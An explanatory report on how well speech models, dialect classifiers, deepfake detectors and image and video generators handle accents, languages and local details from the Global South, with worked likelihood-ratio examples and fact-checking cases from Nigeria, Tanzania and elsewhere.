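In many voice systems, a speech recogniser turns the recording into text, and a language model then receives only the text. If a speaker from Glasgow and a speaker from Lagos both say "the soldiers are at the bridge", a good recogniser produces the same sentence for both. The language model can't recover the accent from that sentence, however much its training data covered accents. Dialect words can still reach the language model if the recogniser doesn't replace them with standard ones.

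A transcript that records sounds instead of spellings keeps more of the speaker's accent. Bharadwaj and colleagues give an example from Bangru, a dialect of the north Indian language Haryanvi. Its speakers tend to double some consonants, so "cooler" sounds more like "kullar" than "koolar", a difference that ordinary spelling doesn't show.

A speech language model works much like a vision-language model, except that its encoder turns a recording instead of an image into lists of numbers. The accent can therefore reach the language model. However, *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (Thebaud, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers train these models mainly to understand what people say. An ideal transcription is the same whatever the speaker's accent, so training may teach the model to ignore the accent.

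Even so, speech recognisers retain a lot of information about accents. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained a small classifier on the internal activity of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, to identify people's first language from their English. The classifier had an F1 score of 84.3, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no such training, scored 43.9.

### Good transcripts, wrong accents

The clearest contrast between understanding and identifying comes from Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Voice Behind the Words*. They used voice cloning to produce the same English questions in six accents: Chinese, Eastern European, Indian, Latin American, Southern British and mainstream US. They then asked three open models to identify the accent in 180 recordings, 30 for each accent. (The scores imply 180 answers in total, or 60 per model.)

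The models got 35 right, or 19.4%, while random guessing would score 16.7%. They answered "US English" 171 times, which accounts for 30 of the 35 correct answers. They identified five of the 150 recordings with other accents, three Southern British and two Indian, and none of the Chinese, Eastern European or Latin American ones. Judging by the separate scores, all five of those correct answers came from one model, Qwen3-Omni.

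Two of the models, Qwen3-Omni and OmniVinci, transcribed the recordings accurately. Their word error rate, which is like the character error rate for signs but counts words, was between 5.8% and 9.1% for every accent. The third model, LFM2-Audio, had an overall word error rate of 50.1%, partly because it sometimes answered the question instead of transcribing it.

A model can also transcribe African accents well without being able to identify where the speaker is from. In Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues' *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash had a word error rate of 12.5% on African-accented conversations and 26.5% on read speech with a wider range of accents. The better transcripts could help a journalist follow an interview, but they don't show that Gemini can tell a Ghanaian speaker from a Kenyan one.

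The cloned voices are a weakness of the six-accent test. Each accent came from only two speakers, and cloning may have made the accents fainter. Whisper's error rate was almost the same for all six, which could mean either that it handles accents well or that the clones had little accent left. Testing whether people could identify the accents in the clones would have helped.

The voices did seem to affect the models' answers. Human judges who saw only the written answers rated those given to Eastern European and Chinese voices as significantly less helpful than those given to US voices. So a model may respond to an accent it can't name. But each accent was represented by two voices, so other features of those voices could explain the difference.

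### Why the guesses pile up around New Delhi

The Hindi recordings in PRiSM are of real people, so cloning can't explain the poor results there. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 6.5% and Qwen3-Omni 5.3%, not far above the 3.3% that always naming the most common location would score. About 65% of Gemini's guesses fell into three or four clusters near New Delhi, and Qwen3-Omni named New Delhi for nearly every speaker. Models seem to name the capital when they recognize the language but can't place the speaker, as with "US English" in the other test.

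Specialised systems did much better. Bharadwaj and colleagues used several speech recognisers to transcribe each recording phonetically, then trained small classifiers to predict the location from the transcripts. The best combination was right 45.7% of the time. The classifiers' average error was 146 km, in a region about 1,500 km wide and 1,700 km long.

Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that general models lack fine phonetic perception, but when Gemini wrote the phonetic transcripts, the trained classifier still found the right location 33.2% of the time. Gemini's transcripts evidently captured quite a lot that distinguishes the speakers. Gemini may instead have lacked knowledge of which sounds belong where, or the ability to apply that knowledge when asked for a location. However, the classifier had the advantage of training on examples from the same collection, and it could also have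 picked up incidental clues such as clip length.

### Does reasoning help?

Switching on Gemini's reasoning lowered its F1 score from 32.7 to 24.9 on another PRiSM task, identifying an English speaker's accent group. Even without reasoning, Gemini had labelled 28.5% of South Asian accents and 25.8% of Slavic and Balkan ones as Romance, the group that includes Spanish and Italian. In 65% of the cases where it wrongly chose Romance, its written reasoning cited "syllable-timed rhythm", a broad clue that many unrelated accents share.

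The score of 32.7 was still the best of any system on this task. The classifier built on Whisper scored 24.3, but it had done far better on the other set of recordings, so a specialised tool can lose its advantage when the recordings change.

Reasoning had the opposite effect in Wang, Lin and colleagues' *HearSay Benchmark* (2026), which tests whether models can infer private facts about people from their voices. Step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen3-Omni-Flash's accuracy on accents by 22.1 points. Wang and colleagues call this a 4.5-fold improvement, which implies a rise from about 6% to 28%. A model that starts so low has more room to improve, and 28% is still a poor score. A checker can't assume that a longer explanation of an accent is better, especially if it relies on a feature as common as rhythm.

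### Do newer or larger models do better?

On the HearSay recordings, which come mostly from public lectures, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 54.1% of accents, compared with 39.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o-Audio identified only 6.5%, but it refused to answer 54.4% of the time. Some models treat a question about someone's accent as an invasion of privacy, so a refusal doesn't show that the model can't recognize the accent.

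Thebaud and colleagues report a much higher score for a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash. They asked it whether pairs of celebrity recordings came from the same person and told it to consider features such as accent. When the model named an accent, that accent matched the speaker's nationality 85.0% of the time. But 63.9% of the speakers in the collection are American and 17.2% are British, so a model that recognised only those two groups could score about 81%. The score is therefore weak evidence that the model recognises other accents. Nationality is also an unreliable guide to a migrant's accent. If an American citizen who grew up in Mexico has a Mexican accent, a model that identifies it correctly is marked wrong.

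Sound can help models locate a recording even when the accent doesn't. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 1,444 recordings from 72 countries and territories in *The Sonar Moment*. Gemini 3 Pro named the right continent for 82% of them, the right country for 51% and the right city for 11%. Its average error was 1,548 km when the recording contained speech and 3,727 km when it didn't. The language spoken probably explains much of this difference. Birdsong, traffic and calls to prayer also provide clues. The strongest models increasingly failed because they committed to a single clue, while many open models misidentified the language.

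These studies don't cover the strongest models of late 2026, and there is no standard accent test for tracking progress. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) found no convenient existing test, so it built one from 1,000 recordings with four answer options each.

### Specialised dialect classifiers

For *Voxlect*, Feng and colleagues trained classifiers on more than two million recordings from 30 public collections. Each classifier chooses from a fixed list of dialects or regional languages. The table shows results for the version built on Whisper-Large.

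| Speech | Labels to choose from | Accuracy (%) | F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian Portuguese | 3 | 98.6 | 98.0 |
| Thai | 4 | 96.3 | 94.3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 94.2 | 92.3 |
| French | 4 | 87.0 | 71.2 |
| English | 16 | 83.0 | 75.5 |
| Mandarin and Cantonese | 8 | 82.5 | 70.2 |
| Spanish | 6 | 77.8 | 78.9 |
| Indian languages and Indian English | 23 | 77.1 | 76.7 |

These scores are far higher than the general models' scores, but the labels are often too broad for a fact-checker. "Levantine" Arabic covers several countries, so the label doesn't distinguish a Lebanese speaker from a Syrian one. The English classifier puts African accents from outside South Africa under "Other", together with Finnish ones, so even if it made no errors, it couldn't show that a supposed Nigerian officer sounds Kenyan.

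Neighbouring dialects are also the easiest to confuse. The classifier labelled 17.1% of Urdu recordings as Hindi, and it often mistook Central American and Caribbean Spanish for the variety spoken in Peru and nearby countries. For the Indian languages, F1 was 65.9 on recordings of up to six seconds and 97.1 on longer ones, so a few shouted words in a viral video may not be enough speech to classify.

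The classifiers could also do worse on such videos if training on people reading aloud doesn't prepare them for natural speech, which Feng and colleagues didn't test. Recordings of some dialects, such as African French, came partly from their own collections, so a classifier may have learned how those recordings sound as well as how the people speak.

Language models can also work from phonetic transcripts and written notes on each dialect. In *Can LLM Agents Identify Spoken Dialects like a Linguist?*, Bystrich, Hamm and colleagues (2026) tested this on 80 recordings of Swiss German from two dialect regions. GPT-4o mini was right 47.8% of the time on its own, slightly worse than chance. It reached 58.0% as an agent that analysed vowels and consonants in one step and broader features in another, using dialect maps and the history of the vowels. A classifier trained on the audio scored 66.3%,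 and a linguist with the same transcripts and notes scored 72.5%.

With only 80 recordings, the agent's 58.0% could easily be luck. The linguist's score is more informative because it counts the 22 cases the linguist declined to decide as half right, and the linguist was right in 81% of the other 58. Early tests suggested that letting the language model decline too might make it do worse. GPT-4o mini also invented sounds when matching the transcript to standard German words. GPT-5 did this matching almost perfectly in a few spot checks, so a stronger model might narrow the gap.

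### Detectors and unfamiliar voices

A checker can run the recording through an AI-media detector instead of judging the accent. The detector scores each clip and labels those above a cut-off as fake. Researchers often report the equal error rate, the error rate at the cut-off where the share of real clips flagged as fake equals the share of fake clips missed.

In *IndieFake Dataset*, Kumar, Verma and More (2025) collected real and fake English recordings of 50 Indian speakers. They trained five detectors on ASVspoof21, a large standard collection with little linguistic diversity, and tested them on the Indian recordings and on In-The-Wild, a collection without Indian speakers. All five were less accurate on the Indian recordings. The detector that did best on In-The-Wild was 76.4% accurate there and 46.3% accurate on the Indian recordings.

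The best detector's equal error rate, however, barely changed, from 23.3% to 24.4%, and two of the five detectors had a lower rate on the Indian voices. The best detector could therefore separate real from fake Indian clips about as well as before, but its usual cut-off was wrong for them. Differences in recording quality or in how the fakes were made could have caused this as easily as accent. Training on other Indian speakers raised one detector's accuracy from 57.0% to 94.0%.

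The drop is larger for unfamiliar languages. In *Bridging the SEA Gap*, Chetia Phukan, Girish and colleagues (2026) built SEA-CF, a benchmark of real and fake speech in Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Vietnamese, Hindi and Tamil. A detector trained on English and Chinese was 94.1% accurate in those two languages but 70.7% accurate on SEA-CF. Its equal error rate rose from 6.8% to 28.1%. At the cut-off where it misses fakes and flags genuine speech at the same rate, it would therefore wrongly flag about 28 of every 100 genuine recordings.

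The two test sets differ in the audio software used to make the fakes as well as in language. But when Chetia Phukan and colleagues trained the same type of detector on both sets, it was still less accurate on SEA-CF, at 87.0% compared with 93.1%. Their own small model, also trained on both, reached 98.4% on SEA-CF and 97.1% on fakes made with software not used in its training data. Detectors can evidently learn to spot fakes in these languages when they are trained on recordings in them.

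An accent check would not catch the fakes in SEA-CF, because the researchers made them by compressing real recordings and rebuilding the sound, which keeps the speaker's voice and pronunciation. Other fakes may get the accent wrong. Feng and colleagues had a speech generator imitate five varieties of Chinese and asked native speakers to rate the results out of five. Cantonese scored 3.50 and the Tianjin dialect 1.90. A listener from Tianjin might well notice a fake Tianjin accent that someone who knows only standard Mandarin might miss.

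### Matching a voice to a visible place

None of these studies pairs a voice with a visible place, and no published test appears to do so. A direct test could use the same design as one for pictures, replacing some of the voices in street videos with recordings from elsewhere. It would need many unaltered videos in which someone sounds foreign, because such scenes are common.

Migrants are the obvious example. Suppose a share m of the people who speak in genuine clips from a city have an accent from elsewhere, and a classifier identifies accents correctly with probability a. A checker who flags every accent that isn't local will flag at least

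ma + (1 − m)(1 − a)

of the genuine speakers. If 15% come from elsewhere and the classifier is right 85% of the time, that is about 25 in every 100. Half of these are migrants whose accents it identified correctly, so a better classifier wouldn't remove them.

The accent in a broadcast may not match the place shown. A newsreader in Cairo, Beirut or Rabat may speak Modern Standard Arabic, which Feng and colleagues treat as a separate category because it doesn't belong to one region. Foreign correspondents bring their own accents, and the voice on a clip may belong to a narrator or translator who was never at the scene.

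A tool can even misidentify the language someone is speaking when it is their second language. *Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that identify the language of a recording. One system recognised only 14% of Indian-accented English clips as English. In most of the errors, it chose the speaker's first language or a related or neighbouring one, such as Punjabi or Telugu for a Hindi speaker. A checker who trusted this answer could decide that a genuine speech in English had the wrong soundtrack.

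Kim and colleagues found that accented English lies between native English and the speaker's first language in the numbers the system computes. They located the direction û that separates the two groups of native speakers, and removed it from each recording's list of numbers x:

x′ = x − (û · x)û.

This raised recognition of Indian-accented English by 51 to 71 points across five versions of the system and barely affected recognition of native speech. It works by discarding information about accent, which helps the system name the language but removes evidence of where the speaker is from.

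When a recording is said to feature a known person, a checker can compare the voice with genuine recordings of that person instead of judging where the accent is from. General models are poor at this too. In Thebaud and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash had an equal error rate of about 45%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while a dedicated speaker-recognition system stayed below 1%. However, the dedicated system was tested on telling real people apart, and it may do worse on a good voice clone, which is made to sound like the same person.

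## Is a local mistake good evidence that a scene is fabricated?

How strongly a local mistake suggests that a clip is fabricated depends on how much more often that kind of mistake appears in fabricated clips than in authentic ones. An authentic clip can contain a mistake if someone in it wears a costume with a patch that no police force issues, and a fabricated clip can avoid one if a voice clone keeps the speaker's real accent.

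### How much should a flag change the estimate?

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, the chance that a clip is fabricated divided by the chance that it is authentic. When a person or model flags a local mistake,

odds after the flag = odds before × P(flag | fabricated) / P(flag | authentic).

The fraction on the right is called the likelihood ratio.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of every 100 clips a checker receives are fabricated. If a model flags a mistake in 60% of the fabricated clips and 15% of the authentic ones, it flags 12 fabricated clips and 12 authentic ones, so a flag raises the probability that a clip is fabricated from 20% to 50%. If it instead flags 40% of the fabricated clips and 30% of the authentic ones, it flags 8 fabricated clips and 24 authentic ones, and a flag raises the probability to only 25%.

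The absence of a flag isn't strong evidence either. It lowers the probability from 20% to about 11% in the first case and 18% in the second.

Reducing false alarms can help more than catching more fakes. If the first model caught every fake but still flagged 15% of authentic clips, a flagged clip would have a 62.5% chance of being fabricated. If it still caught 60% of fakes but flagged only 5% of authentic clips, the chance would be 75%.

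Two flags with a likelihood ratio of 4 each would raise the probability of fabrication from 20% to 80%, but only if they are independent. A reservist in an old uniform may have an outdated patch, cap badge and shirt colour, all for the same reason. Similarly, a model that mistakes a Kenyan street for a Tanzanian one may then flag every detail it checks.

Nobody appears to have measured how often local mistakes occur in comparable real and fabricated scenes, so the likelihood ratio for such mistakes is unknown. Studies of image and video generators give some idea of the rate in fabricated scenes.

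### How often do generators get places wrong?

Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *CULTURALFRAMES*, had people from 10 countries rate generated pictures of their own country's greetings, etiquette, family life, religion and celebrations. Four generators made 3,637 pictures from 983 short prompts, such as a couple exchanging vows at a Hindu wedding. Three people rated each picture as a full, partial or failed match. They also noted whether any problem involved something stated in the prompt or something people in that country would expect without being told, such as the sacred fire at the wedding.

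The raters gave less than full marks 44% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-Image scored highest, averaging 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Flux scored lowest, averaging 0.63.

However, the 44% of ratings that were low include errors a checker couldn't catch. Half of the low ratings were only about a mismatch with the prompt, which someone who sees the picture online hasn't read. If the prompt asked for children touching their grandfather's feet and the picture shows them hugging him, nothing looks wrong. About 49% of the low ratings, or 22% of all ratings, involved an expectation the prompt didn't state. Some of these were omissions, such as a missing sacred fire, which a real photographer might also leave out of the frame.

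Agreement between the raters was low, at 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They didn't rate any real photographs, so we don't know how often they would have found fault with authentic pictures of their own country. The study therefore gives a rough estimate of how often raters find local mistakes in fabricated scenes, which is the numerator of the likelihood ratio, but no estimate of the denominator.

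Some pictures failed because they were bland. The generators often produced generic or Westernised scenes for South Africa, and raters in Europe and South America struggled to find anything specific to their country. A picture of a generic office may represent Johannesburg poorly without containing any local mistake for a checker to flag.

### When is a stereotype a mistake?

Other pictures have too much local colour. Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, asked Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, for people from 16 countries doing everyday things such as cooking, working and playing football. Thirteen of the countries were in the Global South, and the others were the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The researchers made 25 pictures per prompt and compared them with pictures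 of a person from the same country with no activity specified. They turned each picture into a list of numbers and calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is close to 1 when the pictures are very alike.

The average was 0.74 for the Global South countries and 0.40 for the other three. The Global South countries ranged from 0.63 for Colombia to 0.88 for Papua New Guinea, whose people were shown shirtless and in face paint whatever they were doing. Mexicans were shown wearing sombreros at work, and Egyptians wearing the headcloth of the pharaohs on flights. The measure covers the whole picture, not just clothes, but the researchers also saw the pattern when they looked through the pictures.

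The Egyptian headcloth would be strong evidence of fabrication, since hardly any real airline passenger wears one. The Sudanese pictures are harder to fault because they repeatedly showed white robes and turbans, which Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge are common in Sudan. The stereotype is visible only across the whole set, and a checker usually has one picture.

A model that has learned the same stereotype might accept that picture and flag a real photograph of a Sudanese man in a suit. If it did this often enough, it would flag a larger share of authentic scenes than of fabricated ones. The likelihood ratio would then be below 1, and a flag would be evidence that the scene was real.

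Varied generated pictures aren't necessarily accurate either. Basu and colleagues found 30,818 American kitchens but 144 Moroccan ones in the part of a training collection they examined. The generated pictures of Moroccan kitchens were more varied than those of American kitchens, partly because some of the Moroccan ones didn't contain a kitchen.

### Do generators make more mistakes in the Global South?

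The regional gap is small for famous places. *Are Video Generation Models Geographically Fair?* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) used OpenAI's Sora 2 to generate videos of 500 tourist attractions. People rated the videos against real photographs on a scale from 0 to 5. The average was 3.00 for 178 attractions in the Global South and 3.16 for 271 in the Global North. Europe scored 3.02, Asia 2.93 and Africa 3.00, although the African figure comes from only eight attractions.

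Liu and Zhang conclude that the model's visual knowledge is fairly uniform. Their test was lenient, because it treated any difference of less than a full point as unimportant, including the Americas' lead of 0.69 over Asia. The prompts also included a detailed description of each scene written by GPT-5.1, so the video generator, Sora 2, didn't have to rely only on what it knew about the place. Even with this help, the videos were similarly flawed everywhere, scoring about 3 out of 5.

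A test of still pictures also found small gaps between continents. It has 732 prompts covering 244 countries and regions, each with a checklist of details such as clothing, buildings and livestock. *ToolArtist* (2026) reports that Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 27.8 out of 100 for Africa, 28.8 for Asia and 29.8 for Europe. These low scores don't mean most of the pictures contained mistakes. The checklist for a resin collector on the Yemeni island of Socotra includes grazing goats and stone houses, but a picture without them could still be plausible.

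*CultureVidBench* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring local mistakes. Three people from each of 12 countries rated videos set in their own country, including on whether each video kept out elements from other cultures. On this question, the three commercial generators, Kling 3.0, Veo 3.1 Fast and HappyHorse 1.0, scored 0.70 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the four open ones scored 0.39 to 0.51. Even the commercial generators scored only 0.26 to 0.43 on visible text. HappyHorse, for example, produced a convincing game of shogi, or Japanese chess, with the wrong characters on the pieces.

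The commercial generators also did noticeably worse on Ethiopia, Malaysia and Nigeria, but those country scores come from Gemini 3.1 Pro, not people. Gemini gave much higher scores than the local raters did, rating the same three generators 0.91 to 0.94 for keeping out foreign elements. Other AI judges of generated pictures have also failed to detect local mistakes, so the true gaps between countries could be larger or smaller.

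Relying on an AI judge may change which generator ranks higher. *CultureScore* (Rani, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to answer questions about generated videos from 10 countries. Wan 2.2, an open generator, scored 56.8% and Veo 3.1 Fast scored 51.0%. The local raters in Han and colleagues' study scored Veo much higher than Wan for showing the requested cultural details, 0.77 to 0.49. *CultureScore* also tested Veo on only a tenth of its prompts, so the human ratings are the better guide.

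### Are mistakes in text disappearing?

Garbled lettering has been one of the easier clues to spot, but it is becoming less reliable. *MULTITEXTEDIT* (2026) tests how well generators edit the text on posters. It translates the text on 300 posters into 12 languages and keeps the rest of each design the same, so that differences in the scores would reflect the language. A vision-language model scored the edits from 0 to 5, and its scores agreed fairly well with those of native speakers.

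Averaged over 12 model settings, scores were 0.86 points lower for Hebrew than for English, 0.78 lower for Arabic and 0.70 lower for Bengali, but only 0.18 lower for Spanish. Typical errors included Arabic letters in the wrong order, missing accents in Vietnamese, and Chinese characters that looked convincing but made the wrong word. The size of the gap depended heavily on the generator, as these four show:

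| Generator | English | Average of the other 11 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 | 4.10 | 4.00 |
| GPT-image-1.5 | 4.05 | 3.53 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 3.84 | 3.16 |
| FLUX.1-Kontext-dev | 3.11 | 2.34 |

A forger who uses Nano Banana 2 may therefore leave few of these clues, at least on a poster. Some of the errors also occur on real signs. The benchmark counts missing tone marks in Yoruba as a mistake, but Nigerians often leave them out in everyday writing, so their absence is very weak evidence of fabrication.

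Newer results also show image generators improving. *LoGAN* (2026), a study of translating the text in designs, found Nano Banana Pro significantly better than its predecessor at rendering other languages. In *UltraText Bench* (2026), GPT Image 2 scored 99.35 out of 100, although that test covers only English and Chinese. Realism has improved too. Professional raters for *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) scored pictures from 1 to 10 on faithfulness to the real world, and GPT Image 1 averaged 4.98 while GPT Image 2 averaged 8.80.

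*CULTURALFRAMES* tested generators from 2024 and 2025, so its 44% is probably too high for the best current ones. No similar ratings by local people appear to exist for GPT Image 2, and its English and Chinese scores don't show how well it writes Amharic or Khmer.

As generators improve, checking models will flag fabricated scenes less often, but they will go on flagging authentic ones because sign painters will still misspell words and police officers will still wear old uniforms. Unless the models raise fewer false alarms, the likelihood ratio will fall towards 1, making a flag weaker evidence of fabrication.

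### A fake made from a real photograph

A forger can also avoid local mistakes by starting with a real picture. After Tanzania's election on October 29, 2025, a video on X appeared to show a police officer burning a campaign poster of President Samia Suluhu Hassan. The caption presented the video as proof that even the police were tired of the ruling party.

Africa Check's *AI-Generated Video Falsely Shows Tanzanian Officer 'Burning' President Hassan's Poster* (2025) traces the video to a photograph by Thomas Mukoya of Reuters, published the day after the election. The photograph shows a riot police officer walking past a vandalised poster of Hassan at the Namanga crossing on the border with Kenya. Someone had used AI to animate it. The fact-checkers found the photograph by extracting frames from the video with InVID-WeVerify, a video-verification tool, and running a reverse image search.

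The uniform and the poster came from a real scene, so knowing what Tanzanian police wear would not have exposed the fake. The clues were physical. The officer seemed to hold flames in his bare hands, and his body stretched unnaturally when he kicked the poster. His holstered pistol vanished in some frames and turned into something like a mobile phone in others. Hassan's lips were slightly apart at the start but had closed and changed colour by the end.

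A checker who saw only one frame might have taken the odd holster for a local mistake and looked up Tanzanian police equipment. Comparing frames shows that the object changes from one frame to another, which a real holster would not do.

The fabricated speech by Burkina Faso's leader, Ibrahim Traoré, was probably also based on a real photograph. One version of it had 626,000 likes on Facebook, according to Full Fact. If fakes based on real photographs are common, a local mistake is weaker evidence of fabrication. Suppose that half of the fakes in the first invented example start from real photographs, and that the model flags those no more often than authentic clips. It would then flag 37.5% of all fakes instead of 60%, and a flag would raise the probability of fabrication to 38% instead of 50%.

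Generators can also search for real details to copy. *ToolArtist* trains an open generator, Emu3.5, to look up reference pictures before it draws. On the checklist test, this raised its score from 13.2 to 24.4 for Africa and from 14.8 to 18.7 for Europe. A forger with a tool like this wouldn't need to know what a Philippine police patch looks like if a picture of one is online.

Editing a real scene so that it appears to be in another country is harder. In *Exposing Blindspots*, Seo, Choi and colleagues found that open editing models tended to change the colours and add generic props, but often left the original subject recognisable. Repeated edits made the pictures less accurate for the intended culture, even when standard quality scores stayed level or improved. Local knowledge should be more useful for detecting this kind of fake, because it mixes details from two countries.

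### Real scenes that look wrong

Unlike the Tanzanian video, the scene with the Cairo billboard was authentic, and the billboard really did leave "People's" out of China's name.

Real scenes that look out of place are probably more common among the clips that fact-checkers receive than on ordinary streets, because people share and query what looks odd. A false alarm rate measured on random street photographs would then be lower than the rate a newsroom would see. If a model flags 5% of ordinary photographs but 30% of the authentic ones that readers send in, the newsroom should use the 30% to work out how strongly a flag suggests fabrication.

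### Real footage from somewhere else

Much misleading footage is real but has a false caption. A protest in a neighbouring country can pass for a local one days or months after the Tanzanian election. Africa Check's *Photo Taken in Kenya During 2024 Protests, Not in Tanzania* (2025) traces one widely shared picture to news reports from June 25, 2024. The Star, a Kenyan news outlet, had published it as a scene from Dar es Salaam on election day. Africa Check's *Viral Video Shows 2024 Anti-Tax Protests in Kenya* covers a video that social media users had also placed in Tanzania. A list of the group's reports on allAfrica (2025) includes a third case, a crowd in South Africa marching after a child's death.

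If a Kenyan badge or shop sign is visible in such footage, it is a mismatch with the caption, but not a sign of fabrication. The first invented example can include these cases by dividing its 80 authentic clips into two groups:

| Type of clip | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 20 | 12 |
| Real, but from another place | 10 | 6 |
| Real, with the right place | 70 | 6 |

A flagged clip still has a 50% chance of being fabricated. But 18 of the 24 flagged clips are fabricated or from somewhere else, so there is a 75% chance that the post is misleading. With these figures, a local mistake is better evidence that the caption is wrong than that the footage is fabricated.

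Looking for local mistakes doesn't help when footage shows the right place but is given the wrong date. The German broadcaster DW examined footage that users had shared as showing protests in Nairobi in June 2025. Landmarks in one segment matched the corner of Koinange Street and Kenyatta Avenue in central Nairobi, but someone had already posted the segment on June 25, 2024. Unless something on that corner had changed within the year, every local detail would also fit the 2025 date.

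### Which mistakes are the strongest evidence?

A local mistake is strong evidence of fabrication if it almost never occurs in authentic scenes, even if few fakes contain it. Suppose an error appears in 5% of fabricated clips and 0.1% of authentic ones, a likelihood ratio of 50. If the probability of fabrication was 20% beforehand, finding the error raises it to about 93%. An error that appears in 60% of fabricated clips and 30% of authentic ones would raise it only to 33%.

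A checker who finds a mistake should therefore ask how it could have got into a real scene. An outdated patch or a misspelt shop sign is easy to explain. But if a patch changes shape between frames while the picture is sharp and the officer is standing still, there are few innocent explanations.

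## How well does AI-assisted verification work in the Global South?

Fact-checkers seldom have to judge a picture on its own, because they can also search for news of the event, ask officials, look for earlier copies and run detectors. AI is now used in most of these steps. The evidence on how well it works outside the West consists of individual cases and a few small tests, most of which measure whether a tool can detect AI-generated content rather than whether it has local knowledge.

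### How a desk checks a suspicious clip

On August 28, 2026, a Facebook user posted a 10-second video of men kneeling behind a row of rifles. A white soldier tells the camera that his unit has captured ten armed bandits in a northern village and will hand them over to the Nigerian authorities. The post had more than 158,000 views by September 1. Dubawa's *Video showing foreign soldiers parading bandits in northern Nigeria, AI-generated* (2026) describes how the fact-checkers investigated it:

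1. They searched for details of the alleged arrest and found no credible news report.
2. They checked the social media pages of Nigeria's Defence Headquarters and army, which had announced nothing of the kind. American forces do operate in Nigeria, but both countries' militaries have repeatedly described the foreign presence as non-combatant.
3. They extracted frames and ran them through Google Lens and Yandex, which found no matching pictures.
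4. They ran the video through three detectors. FauxLens scored it at 95%, and VigilAI put the chance of a deepfake at 97%. AI Video Detector gave it a risk score of 61 out of 100, with 64% confidence.

Some of these steps give stronger evidence than others. An image search would find no match for a new fabrication, but it would also find none for real footage filmed that morning. The silence of the press and the army is stronger evidence, because the capture of ten men by foreign troops would be big news in Nigeria. Agreement between three detectors is weaker evidence than it seems if they were trained on similar data. Dubawa calls the agreement proof that the video isn't authentic, which is too strong given its own warning that such tools make mistakes and need other evidence to support them.

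Local knowledge mattered in this check because the checkers knew whose announcements to look for and what foreign troops are supposed to be doing in Nigeria. The published check doesn't discuss the soldiers' uniforms or the speaker's accent, and it doesn't mention a chatbot.

AI can be used for more tasks with other clips. If people are speaking an unfamiliar language, the checker may rely on automatic transcription and translation, and one wrong word can misdirect every later search. The caption on this post was in Nigerian Pidgin ("Eh don happened o"), which a translation tool could mistake for faulty English. If a street is visible, a model can suggest where it might be, and the checker can compare that suggestion with maps and satellite images.

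### Cases from the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force

In 2023, WITNESS set up the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes suspicious files from journalists, fact-checkers and human-rights groups to specialists in media forensics. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) reviews a year of its work. In cases involving Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic, the specialists said that their detectors were less accurate because the training data lacked these language varieties.

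*Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025) describes recordings from Cambodia and Sudan that AI detection tools struggled to assess. In Cambodia, a leaked recording seemed to capture a former prime minister ordering an assassination. Some tools couldn't analyse it because they didn't support Khmer, and others had trouble with the background noise and heavy compression. In Sudan, a walkie-talkie transmission allegedly captured military leaders ordering attacks on civilians. The detectors hadn't been trained on radio speech, and the analysts had little confidence in the results.

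Video causes similar problems. In June 2025, the Force received a clip of an Israeli strike on a Tehran street. Someone had made the clip by filming a monitor as it played security camera footage, and refilming blurs the traces that detectors look for. Also, many detectors analyse faces, so they are of little use for footage of explosions, fires and night-time operations.

Human experts are supposed to catch the detectors' mistakes, but Wojciak and anlen report that several times the experts didn't know the language and context well enough to spot false results and had to rely on the tools alone. Human review is therefore weakest for some of the recordings that the detectors handle worst.

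Verification went better in a case from Bolivia, where a linguist who was a native Spanish speaker identified speech rhythms and grammatical features that helped confirm a supposed recording of the former president, Evo Morales, was authentic. For another recording, supposedly of the businessman Marcelo Claure, one team made its own AI clone of his voice and compared it with the recording. This method requires technical skill and plenty of genuine speech, which may not exist for a less prominent person.

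People send the Force files that are politically important and often hard to resolve, so we can't infer from its failures how often detectors fail on ordinary clips. We also can't use these cases to separate the effect of language from that of noise, since the Cambodian recording had both problems. The earlier experiments with South-East Asian speech do support WITNESS's explanation, because training on the missing languages made detectors more accurate.

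### A checklist for detectors

WITNESS used the cases, along with interviews with fact-checkers and forensic experts, to write a checklist for people who build or choose detectors. In *TRIED*, anlen and Wojciak explain its six elements:

1. **Real conditions.** A detector should cope with compressed, noisy and re-recorded files, or at least warn users when it can't. Poor quality defeated the tools on a video that supposedly showed the Philippine president taking cocaine.
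2. **Explanation.** It should describe what kinds of data it was trained on and point to the part of the file that seems manipulated. Fact-checkers often find a bare confidence score hard to interpret.
3. **Access.** Its price, language, technical demands and privacy rules should suit the people it is meant for. One fact-checker objected to a voice tool that required programming in Python.
4. **Fairness.** Its makers should train and test it on varied faces, languages and accents. Experts found that the training sets of popular detectors consisted largely of white faces, and that content showing other people was more likely to be labelled fake.
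5. **Durability.** Its makers should keep testing and updating it, tell users when they do, and withdraw it once they stop.
6. **Fit with other methods.** It should support a wider investigation that includes witnesses, satellite pictures and related footage.

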